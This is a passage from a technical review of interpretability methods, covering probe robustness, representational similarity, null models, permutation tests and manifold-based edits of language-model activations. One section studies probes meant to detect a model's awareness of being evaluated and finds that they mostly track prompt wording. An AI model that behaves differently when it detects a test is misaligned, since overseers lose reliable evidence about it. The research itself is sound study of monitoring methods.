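Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used all four kinds of text to test whether different models arrange the same inputs in the same way. They compared 16 models, from BERT to Mistral 7B, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each model, they averaged the penultimate layer's activations over the tokens of each text and measured the distance between every pair of texts, $D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(h_i,h_j)$. The alignment of models A and B is the rank correlation between their two sets of distances:

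$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\rho_S\left(D^A,D^B\right)$$

A value of 1 means that both models rank all pairs of texts by similarity in the same order. With 750 texts, there are 280,875 pairs.

The texts came from 750 human-written sentences in seven public datasets. A program called Wuggy replaced content words with nonwords of similar length and spelling. To make the lists, Wu and Khosla removed the function words and shuffled the rest. Both models in a pair always received the same text.

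Natural sentences gave the highest alignment. Replacing a single noun, verb or adjective with a nonword left it at about 0.48. Word lists scored 0.38, jabberwocky sentences 0.34 and nonword lists 0.31. Two other measures, which fit a rotation or a general linear map from one model's activations to the other's, showed the same pattern.

The agreement on nonword lists can't depend on sentence structure or on the meanings of real words. Length and spelling could explain it, since the nonwords copy both from the words they replace, but the experiment did not isolate these factors.

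It is also unclear why alignment falls. Models could differ more in how they process strange text, or the texts could just differ less from one another. Suppose each model's distances are the sum of a part that all models share and a part of its own, with equal variance. The correlation between two models' distances is then 0.5. If the texts no longer differ in topic and the shared variance halves, the correlation drops to 0.33, even though the models' own parts have not grown.

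Wu and Khosla's other results show that ordinary English can produce a drop of this size. Sentences with the same grammatical form had an alignment of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for a more varied set. On web text, alignment was about 0.53 over all pairs but about 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

Wu and Khosla also repeated the test on an independent, human-written set of stimuli from Regev and colleagues, where the differences between word lists, jabberwocky and nonword lists were smaller. Regev's word lists mix words from different sentences, while each of theirs takes all its words from a single sentence and so keeps a hint of its topic. This may be why their word lists did better, though nobody has tested this. Natural sentences led at every depth on the first set, but on the second, nonword lists matched or beat them in the earliest layers.

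Natural sentences therefore have an advantage in later layers for both sets. The early-layer result and the size of the gaps between the unnatural texts depend on how researchers built the stimuli.

### Telling true from false in unfamiliar wording

Probes can often separate a language model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this separation holds when the wording is unfamiliar. They altered statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and reordering their words in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

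They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u)=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. For OLMo, whose training data is public, a text's perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often its six-token sequences appeared in that data.

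The study covered ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families and four sets of statements and questions. It used a linear probe, a small neural network, and a method called P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct. Haller and colleagues retrained the first two on each altered version of the text, so a fall in accuracy could not come from applying an old probe to new wording.

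All three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on unaltered simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B. The score fell as perplexity rose, both in this model and in most of the others. It also fell for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Some results did not fit this pattern. Translation lowered the score without raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't be the whole cause. Negation lowered P(True) but affected neither perplexity nor the two activation probes. Gemma 3 4B barely declined on any dataset, but some of this apparent robustness may not be real. On several datasets, the linear probe's slope and its standard error were both 0.00, possibly because the probe was at chance from the start.

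The slopes are also a poor way to rank models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor a fully standardised slope is a correlation and can't go below −1, and Llama 3.1 70B's slope was −5.30 on one dataset. If the slopes still depend on the scale of each model's own perplexities, a model whose perplexity rises less will have a steeper slope for the same loss.

### Norms, distances and sparsity under input shift

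Perplexity is only an estimate of what a model has seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* trained a small character-level GPT-2 model on stories without typos, so that typos were known to be new to it. When every word contained a typo, the number of different SAE latents active in a passage rose by nearly 30%. The SAE was also trained only on clean text, so some of the extra latents may reflect how poorly it encodes unfamiliar activations. However, typos clearly hurt the performance of Llama 3.1 8B itself, cutting its accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU from 66.7% to 51.0% when they appeared in 5% of the words.

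In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs also distort distances. They trained a 12-layer transformer to infer a linear function, ax + b, from examples in its prompt, with a and b between −1 and 1. When they tested it with coefficients between 1 and 2, the final token's activation was farther from those of earlier tokens than it was on familiar inputs, and this extra distance grew through the middle layers.

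Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly after fine-tuning on mathematics. From about layer 14, the distances were larger on MMLU questions than on mathematical problems. Removing five layers brought the MMLU distances closer to those for mathematics and raised MMLU accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

A single layer can cause much of the distortion. In a linear approximation of layer 3, the typical activation grew by a factor of 1.22 on mathematics questions and 8.49 on religion questions, with nearly all of the change in one direction. The distance between two unfamiliar inputs may therefore be a poor measure of how different their content is.

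Sharma and colleagues argue that removing layers restores the familiar geometry rather than just shrinking everything. Their evidence is a test with the training and test ranges reversed, but the paper's text says distances grew in that test, while a figure caption says they shrank. MMLU questions are also ordinary text and differ from mathematical problems in format and length, either of which could affect distances.

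Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how much of the squared length of the last token's final-layer activation comes from its largest coordinates. This share rose with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer contexts and passages that contradicted what the model had learned. Adding options or context lengthens the prompt, which could itself explain those two results.

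The findings of more active latents and fewer dominant coordinates are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Coordinate sparsity depends on the choice of axes. For example, the vector (1, 0) has all its squared length in one coordinate, but rotating it by 45 degrees splits the squared length equally between two.

### Probe directions that change with the prompt

Even when a prompt is grammatical, its wording can determine what a probe finds. Several groups have looked for a direction that represents a model's awareness of being tested, using the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that look like ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind and paired every version of one with every version of the other, giving 36 pairs of wordings around identical task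 text.

Across ten models, directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37. Unrelated random directions would have a cosine close to zero, so directions from different pairs do share something, but most of each direction is specific to its pair of wordings.

The choice of wording also reversed a conclusion about model size. In four Qwen2.5 models, the probe's score increased with model size for 21 of the 36 pairs and decreased for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Four models are too few to estimate that percentage precisely, but the trends also went in both directions in two other model families.

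A classifier that only counted words separated the evaluation prompts from the ordinary-use prompts in the standard test set with an AUROC of 0.993. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the format of a question.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. Telling the model that it was "opposite day" reversed their order along it. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a more robust direction. During role-play conversations, the order still reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

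### Why a probe fails on strange text

A network might not compute the property at all from such text. It might compute it but express it weakly, or at a different layer or token. Or it might express it clearly along a direction that the probe never learned. A probe trained on ordinary text can fail in all three cases, so researchers need other comparisons:

| Explanation | Probe retrained on the strange text | Model's own answers on that text |
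|---|---|---|
| The structure is absent | At chance at every layer and token | Near chance |
| It is present but poorly expressed | Weak, but better with more data or at another layer or token | May be right more often than the probe suggests |
| The original probe does not transfer | Accurate | Often right |

Many studies report results only for the original probe. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Nobody retrained the probe on the paraphrases, so the drop could be a failure of transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a loss of only 7.2% on paraphrases, but these mostly add a phrase such as "Simply put" before an unchanged answer.

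A score well below 0.5 is informative. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe that scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. Reversing its predictions would give about 0.72, so the information was present but the probe had the wrong sign.

Earlier work found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues' retrained probes worked just as well on negated statements, so the earlier probes had failed to transfer. Training on broader data can also prevent this failure. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) cites probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities that reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish translations. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.50.

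Retraining did not restore the separation for typos and reordered sentences, which makes a simple failure of transfer unlikely. The structure may still be present, however, because Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original text and read only the last token. In "Much to learn, you still have", that token comes from a different part of the sentence than it would in normal order, so the relevant information may be elsewhere.

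A better test would retrain the probe at every layer and at several tokens, with increasing amounts of data, and compare its predictions with the model's answers to the same altered statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) does part of this by comparing a probe transferred from simple statements to negated ones with the model's true-or-false answers. This comparison can also reveal information that the model fails to use, as may have happened when negation lowered P(True) but did not affect the activation probes.

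The altered text must also keep the information needed to judge whether the statement is true. Haller and colleagues made up to five random character changes per statement. If these changes fall on a city's name, the statement may no longer identify the city, and no probe could determine whether it is true. People who know the original facts could check for this by judging the altered statements first.

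## Null models and statistical tests for separating artefacts from structure

Retraining a probe on altered text tests one alternative explanation for its failure, that the original direction did not transfer. Other results have different alternative explanations, which researchers can test with null models. A null model generates the results to expect if the alternative explanation were true and the claimed structure were absent, and researchers check whether the real result differs clearly from them. Every null model keeps some properties of the data and destroys others, so researchers have to choose one that suits the explanation they want to test.

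### Probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang's comparison with random labels, the standard check for probes that memorise, is called a control task. Each word keeps the same random label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. Barez and colleagues define the probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on the random labels, its 95% on the real ones would be weak evidence about the activations.

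A control with random labels must still let the probe use the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separated hidden states that led to a recovery from states that led to failure. The suspected shortcut was position in the text, because success rates differed between positions. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made the individual outcomes random. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot fully explain their performance.

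Selectivity can mislead when reported without the real and control probes' scores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical links, because a random label fixed to each word is easier to learn than a property that depends on the whole sentence. In the paper's tests of probes for statistics of short word sequences, which used sequences absent from training, the control probe did worse than guessing the average every time, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score.

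Holding out whole words is sometimes simpler. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of character counting, argues that it needs no control task because its test words never appear in training and its probe is a single linear layer. This prevents the probe from memorising words, though not from using other shortcuts such as word length. Holding out words can lower accuracy sharply. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier probe by Ravichander and colleagues that judged whether one word names a broader category than another. Its accuracy was above 0.90 when one of the two words had appeared in training and below 0.60, close to chance, when both were new.

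As a control, Cao and colleagues replace the representations with random ones and subtract the resulting score from the original. If each word keeps its own random vector, a probe can still exploit imbalances in the data, such as a word that is nearly always the broader category, and the subtraction removes that part of the score.

### Architecture and simple statistics

An untrained network shows what the architecture produces without learning. Janiak and colleagues used untrained OLMo models as controls of this kind, and Makelov and colleagues used a randomised MLP block. A probe for a property of single words can still score well above chance on an untrained network, because random weights give each token its own vector.

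Surrogate activations test whether chosen statistics, such as norm or covariance, are enough to produce a result. Matching covariance made SAE errors in GPT-2 look ordinary. The surrogate should keep everything except the claimed structure, so two measurements on the same activations can need different null models.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) illustrates this with eight experimental conditions. One of its scores is the accuracy of a linear classifier that divides the conditions into two groups, and the null model for this score shuffles the labels but leaves the activations unchanged. Two other scores measure whether a direction that separates some conditions also separates others. On these scores, any readable difference between conditions could beat a label shuffle, even if the differences aren't parallel, so the null model instead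 reorders the activation coordinates, using a different order for each condition. This preserves all distances within a condition but destroys the alignment between conditions. It may also destroy too much other structure, because language model activations often share a large common component, and separate reorderings scatter it, which moves the conditions apart.

### Permutation tests and the right unit

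To test whether a statistic differs between two groups, a researcher can shuffle the group labels B times and count the shuffles, b, in which the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the observed labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. If 4 of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The smallest p possible with 999 shuffles is 0.001.

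The test assumes exchangeability: if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the labels does not change the probability of the data. Measurements that come in clusters usually violate this. Suppose a researcher takes ten base activations, five from each of two classes, and measures the network's response along 20 directions from each, for 200 measurements in all. Suppose also that half of the total variance lies between base activations, which is an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then

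$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{200}{1+(20-1)\times 0.5}=\frac{200}{10.5}\approx 19$$

Shuffling all 200 measurements breaks up the clusters and makes the shuffled differences about 3.2 times too small. When no real difference exists, such a test would still give a significant result at the 5% level more than half the time. Adding directions hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 with ten base activations.

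The researcher should shuffle the labels of whole base activations instead. Ten base activations can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. If every base activation has both kinds of measurement, as in Richards's comparison of planes, the researcher should swap the labels within each base activation.

For text, the unit may be a whole sequence or a whole task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track a network's state through sequences such as strings of brackets. As a control, it shuffled complete sets of labels between sequences. On the bracket task, the real probes reached 100% accuracy, while the control probes stayed at about 24%, the accuracy possible from position alone.

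In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) looked for an internal difference between knowledge questions and reasoning questions in five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They used eight MMLU subjects of each type, with 100 questions per subject. All questions in a subject share one label, so the study has 16 units rather than 1,600. They tested each probe on subjects left out of its training data. For the null results, they chose the best layer again and retrained the probe for each of the 12,870 ways of splitting the subjects into two groups of eight, so that the null and real results came from the same search procedure.

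The probes' macro-F1, which weights both groups equally, was 0.78 to 0.81, with p-values between 0.0016 and 0.0042. When the subjects were divided into arbitrary groups, a probe tested on subjects from its training data also reached significance, but one tested on unseen subjects did not.

A valid permutation test shows that labels and activations are related, but not why. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad therefore trained an equally simple classifier on short character sequences from the prompts. The probes trained on activations scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher, with p-values between 0.18 and 0.44. The wording of the questions could therefore explain most of the probes' performance.

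### Adjusting for displacement

Two groups of test points can get different scores because one group lies farther from natural data. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 for each unit of distance, and the groups have mean distances of 6 and 4. The first group then scores 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1.0 higher on average, even if the groups differ in no other way. A permutation test would correctly show that this difference is significant, even though it has no structural cause.

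One remedy is matching, which compares only test points with about the same displacement. It is safer to select existing points than to rescale them until they match, because rescaling moves them again. The other remedy is regression:

$$\text{score}=a+g\cdot\text{group}+s\cdot\text{displacement}$$

Here group is 1 or 0, and g is the expected difference between the groups at equal displacement. If the observed difference is 1.4, the slope s is 0.5 and the groups' mean displacements differ by 2, then displacement accounts for 1.0 of the difference and g is 0.4. Richards's adjustment in Gemma did not estimate g.

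Regression can separate the effect of group from the effect of displacement only if the groups' displacements overlap. Suppose one group's displacements run from 3.5 to 4.5 and the other's from 5.5 to 6.5, and the score is flat except for a jump of 1 at displacement 5. The slope within each group is zero, so the regression attributes the whole jump to group, although displacement caused all of it.

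Measurement error also leaves part of the artefact in place. If random error makes up half of the variance in measured displacement within each group, the fitted slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The adjustment removes only half of the spurious difference, and the rest can be mistaken for structure. All the available measures of displacement are imperfect, so a difference that shrinks after adjustment but does not disappear is inconclusive.

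Displacement is sometimes part of the effect being studied. If typos reduce a model's accuracy by pushing its activations into unfamiliar regions, comparing clean and misspelt text at equal displacement would remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure. Whether to adjust for displacement therefore depends on the causal claim and cannot be determined from the data alone.

### Phantom oscillations

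Principal components can contain waves when the data do not. Shinn (2023) described these "phantom oscillations". In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) concluded more generally that the directions PCA finds need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

Smoothness is one cause of artefacts. If activations change gradually along a sequence, and the similarity of two activations depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, PCA returns approximate sine and cosine waves, whatever the activations represent. Su-Chan Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position, and relates their principal components to the Fourier transform.

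Principal component analysis can produce convincing waves from a random walk in many dimensions, even though each step goes in a new random direction. The first principal component traces half a cosine wave over time, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. These three explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. Plotting the first two against each other gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta-1$, and adding the third twists the curve.

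The first six principal components of a high-dimensional random walk explain about 91% of its variance. For the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first six explain 95%, so this figure and the curve's twisted shape are weak evidence of anything beyond gradual change. Gurnee and colleagues' substitution experiment is better evidence that the model uses these activations.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) considered this problem in *From Neurons to Neutrons*. Their networks predicted properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components. Phantom oscillations typically have one frequency per component, and slower waves explain more variance. The learned vectors also separated even numbers from odd ones, a pattern that gradual change cannot produce. The networks retained most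 of their accuracy when Kitouni and colleagues kept only the leading components.

This is good evidence that the components carry useful information, but weaker evidence for the helix itself. A direct test would be to simulate vectors that change as smoothly as the learned ones, run the same PCA, and count how often a similar helix appears. Shuffling the order of the numbers would not be enough, because it destroys smoothness along with any true period.

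### The random-concept challenge

Some geometric patterns appear by default in high-dimensional spaces. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that language models encode hierarchies of concepts as right angles. They studied unembeddings, the vectors that convert a model's final activation into a score for each token. They whitened these vectors to give them equal variance in every direction, then estimated a vector for each concept from the words that belong to it.

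"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" predicts that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Measurements in Gemma 2B matched this prediction for hundreds of concepts from the dictionary database WordNet. The vectors for categories such as mammals, birds and fish also formed the corners of a simplex, which generalises a triangle to any number of dimensions.

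In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories. One of these, listed in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories also produced right angles and simplices, and so did animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained unembeddings. They attributed these results to whitening and high dimension.

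The objection to the simplices is sound. A handful of vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, so finding one is not evidence about meaning. The right angles need a different explanation, because random vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other would not produce them. If a parent vector p and a child vector c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, whereas a right angle would give 0.

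The right angles appear because the child's words are also among the parent's. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Let a made-up parent category contain the first three and a child category contain only the first. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, then

$$p=\tfrac13(e_1+e_2+e_3),\qquad c=e_1,\qquad p\cdot(c-p)=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

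Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which would make the result −2, but the average matches the scaling in the original theory.

Kiho Park, the first author of the original work, agreed that its experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and added several. In the shuffled baselines, each word received another word's unembedding.

| Unembeddings | Words used to estimate the vectors | Cosine between p and c − p |
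|---|---|---|
| Trained | All | Near 0 |
| Trained, with a random concept as parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 |
| Trained | Separate 70% samples for each concept | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | Separate 70% samples for each concept | About −0.2 |

The shuffled result with all words confirms that inclusion alone creates a right angle. Sampling the words separately breaks the inclusion, and then only the trained unembeddings still give a right angle. The last row agrees with the calculation for random vectors, which gives −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent and −0.19 if it has a third as many.

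The new baselines support part of the claim by showing that words in a real category share a common component, so a sample of them gives nearly the same vector as the full set. They are weaker evidence of hierarchy. If a parent category consists entirely of its children, its average vector p is the weighted average of the child vectors c, and the products p·(c − p) must average to zero with the same weights, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues estimate their vectors by a discriminant analysis that they describe as similar to averaging, so much the same should hold for their vectors. A stricter null model would place real categories, such as birds and tools, under made-up parents.

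The similarity between sibling concepts is better evidence of structure. In the trained unembeddings, concepts that are close in WordNet, such as mammals and birds, had similar vectors. After shuffling, sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular, so neither whitening nor inclusion explains their similarity.

The two groups also disagreed about opposite concepts. Golechha and colleagues expected "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions and presented a plot in which they looked perpendicular. Park answered that the plot contained no estimate of the "joy" vector, and that the cosine between the two vectors was 0.22 when properly estimated. Random vectors in this space usually have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the two concepts are clearly related. Their cosine can be positive even though they are opposites, because both are emotions.

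### Arithmetic shapes that belong to another quantity

A shape in a model's activations can be real and still reflect a different quantity from the one a researcher has probed. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (November 2026), Kumar, Prasad and colleagues tested for this in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They recorded activations at the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications, and looked for 108 quantities such as operands, carries and digits of the answer. They judged each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing separately.

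| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Average activations for different values vary more than in 99% of 1,000 label shuffles | 1,445 of 1,620 cells without preprocessing |
| Supported shape | A named shape, such as a circle or helix, beats a cubic curve by a set margin | One exact shape clearly best in 338 of 1,457 fitted cells |
| Owned | Evidence for the shape grows after the removal of related quantities | 253 of 1,330 cells |
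| Causally used | Removing the shape's directions has an effect on the answer's logit that differs by at least 0.5 from that of random directions | 41% of owned and 42% of inherited shapes |

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests, so a probe's accuracy alone would have greatly overstated what the researchers knew.

A shape found for one arithmetic quantity may be inherited from another, because arithmetic quantities determine one another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21. The average activation for each final digit is therefore a weighted average of the average activations for the products that end in it, so any curve through the final digits could be inherited from the products. Kumar and colleagues classed the final digit's shape as inherited in all 30 multiplication cells that received a verdict.

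The figure of 81% inherited is harder to interpret than it looks because a shape counts as inherited if removing related quantities weakens its evidence at all, even when strong evidence remains. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that this removal can delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, and that a shape could look owned when it is not if a related quantity is missing from their list.

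In all 338 clear cases, the winning shape was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes) or a curve on a torus. These are the most flexible candidates, with five and four adjustable features respectively, while the others have at most three. The comparison penalises unused flexibility, but it treats thousands of arithmetic problems as independent evidence. Problems with the same value share any deviation of their average from a cubic curve, so treating them as independent is much like counting 200 clustered measurements as 200 base activations. For the main quantities, the median margin in the clear cases was 10,866 nats (a unit of log evidence), when 5 would have been enough.

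The search for a period has a related weakness, because its null model shuffles the order of the values, which destroys smoothness as well as any periodicity. Running the whole procedure on simulated smooth curves without a period would show how often it selects a ribbon by default.

As Kumar and colleagues note, the causal test also doesn't control for how far each removal moves an activation. Five random directions in 4,096 dimensions account for about 0.1% of the variance on average, so removing them barely moves an activation, whereas the shape's directions account for much more. A fairer comparison would use random changes of the same length as those made by removing the shape's directions.

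### Searches and null results

A researcher who tests many layers, heads or metrics will find some impressive results by chance. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%.

The maximum test corrects for trying several metrics and cut-offs by repeating the whole search in every shuffle and recording the best result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) applies it to a finding in Gemma 4 31B. Four attention heads that had mattered in ablation experiments all ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads for copying text. Shuffling the scores 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0013. Taking the best result across three metrics and three cut-offs in each shuffle raised the p-value to 0.0133, which is about ten times as high but still fairly small.

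When researchers expect many real effects, they can limit the proportion of false discoveries instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts m p-values and finds the largest rank k at which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from m tests and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the target false discovery rate. It then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.6 with q = 0.05, it accepts four. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, accepts one. Neither correction fixes a test that used the wrong unit of analysis.

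A high p-value does not show that an effect is absent. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad say that their study could not exclude moderate effects. To support a claim of absence, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.05, and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. Intervals from −0.02 to 0.04 and from −0.06 to 0.08 both include zero, but the first supports practical equivalence at the 5% level, while the second leaves the question open.

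Preregistration fixes such choices before anyone sees the results. Because Richards preregistered a threshold, the reversal in Gemma clearly counted as a failed prediction. Kumar and colleagues listed the related quantities before their experiments, and Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad fixed their threshold of 0.01 before summarising the main results. Without such a record, readers cannot tell how many other null models or displacement measures an analyst tried.

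### An order for the controls

The cheapest controls can save a researcher from running the expensive ones, so a sensible order is:

1. Write down the claim, the independent unit, the smallest effect that matters and every layer, metric and setting in the search.
2. Run the full analysis on simulated data that are as smooth and high-dimensional as the real data but lack the claimed shape. Then plant a known effect and check that the analysis finds it.
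3. Test probes on held-out words, stimuli or tasks, and compare them with a control task and a classifier that uses only the text.
4. Permute the labels of whole units and repeat the entire search in every permutation.
5. Repeat the measurement in an untrained network and on surrogates that keep the simple statistics.
6. Plot each group's displacement. Match or adjust if the groups overlap and displacement is not part of the claimed effect, and otherwise collect new test points.
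7. Remove related variables, then intervene on what remains and compare the effect with that of random changes of equal length.
8. Correct for all the tests in the search, and use an equivalence test for any claim that an effect is absent.

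## Keeping test points close to natural data

Matching and regression deal with displacement after an experiment produces it. Researchers can also limit displacement beforehand by building test points near natural activations. Every such method relies on an estimate of where those activations lie, and several recent results depend heavily on that estimate.

### Swapping in whole natural activations

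The simplest method replaces an entire activation with one that the same model produced on another input. This avoids unnatural combinations of coordinates but reduces precision. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that swapping the whole activation may transfer several properties at once, including the content and how far the computation has progressed. Using two prompts that differ by a single word reduces the number of properties that can change, but rarely to one.

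Whole swaps are therefore most useful as a reference for narrower edits. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a whole swap beside every patch restricted to a few directions. It doesn't treat the whole swap as an upper limit because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz also found, a restricted patch can have a larger effect.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies the same idea to steering. In addition to the usual steering vector, it tests the activation the model produces on the correct prompt, and a vector in the steering direction scaled to the length of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. If a vector works only at several times that length, its success is poor evidence about how the model normally does the task.

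### Projecting a step onto the tangent space

To change one property and leave the rest alone, a researcher can plan any step δ and keep only the part that runs along the manifold. If the columns of B are perpendicular tangent directions of length 1, the projected step is

$$\delta_T = BB^\top\delta$$

A step of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) from the point (1, 0, 0) on the unit circle in the xy-plane ends 0.52 from the circle. Projecting the step onto the tangent line at that point gives (0, 0.3, 0), which ends only 0.04 away. Because the circle curves, taking several short steps and recomputing the projection before each one stays closer to it than taking one long step.

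In *MANCE* (2026), Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar use this procedure for concept erasure, which removes one kind of information from activations, such as a person's gender, while preserving the rest. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current activations, and find the direction u in which its prediction changes fastest. To save time, the method retrains the network only every eighth round.
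2. Find the natural activations nearest to the activation x, and use PCA to estimate the tangent directions B and the neighbours' spread σ along each.
3. Project u onto the tangent directions, giving more weight to those with a larger spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction û.
4. Move x by

$$\tilde x = x-\lambda\langle x,\hat u\rangle\hat u,\qquad \lambda=\min\left(\lambda_{\max},\ \frac{\varepsilon r}{|\langle x,\hat u\rangle|}\right)$$

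Here r is the average distance to the neighbours, so no step is longer than a fraction ε of that distance. The neighbours always come from the original activations, so the reference set doesn't drift as edits accumulate. The tangent estimates are still less reliable where data are sparse or the manifold bends sharply.

The tests on language models covered 13 models and three concepts, for a total of 39 settings. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage, the number of percentage points by which a newly trained probe beats always guessing the most common answer. They also limited how much an edit could lower accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when erasing gender. With that limit set at 1 point, LEACE, a standard linear method, left 19.1 points of leakage. Adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 points.

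The best version, MANCE++, first removes differences between the classes' means and the main difference between their covariances. Avitan and colleagues compared it with a version that follows the full gradient instead of its projection:

| Version | Limit of 1 point: leakage | Settings within limit | Limit of 5 points: leakage | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |
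| Full gradient | 5.7 | 20 of 39 | 10.0 | 32 of 39 |

Avitan and colleagues credit the projection for the difference, but the second version also lacks the cap on step length. It uses the average λ from MANCE++ for every activation, so the steps still vary in length. Suppose two activations have components of 0.1 and 2 along the erasure direction, and MANCE++ moves each by the maximum length of 1. Their λ values are then 10 and 0.5, which average 5.25. Using 5.25 for both would move the second activation by 10.5. The results support small steps along the tangent over large steps in any direction, but they don't show how much the tangent contributes by itself.

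### Moving along a fitted curve or surface

For longer moves, researchers can fit a curve to natural activations and follow it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) is the main study of this approach. It uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages.

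Wurgaft and colleagues fit two curves for each concept. For the activation curve, they average the reduced activations of all questions with the same answer and pass a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the averages in their known order. For the behaviour curve, they take the model's probabilities for the possible answers, plus one category for everything else, and average them over the same groups of questions. They then replace each averaged probability by its square root. Ordinary distance then becomes the Hellinger distance between sets of probabilities:

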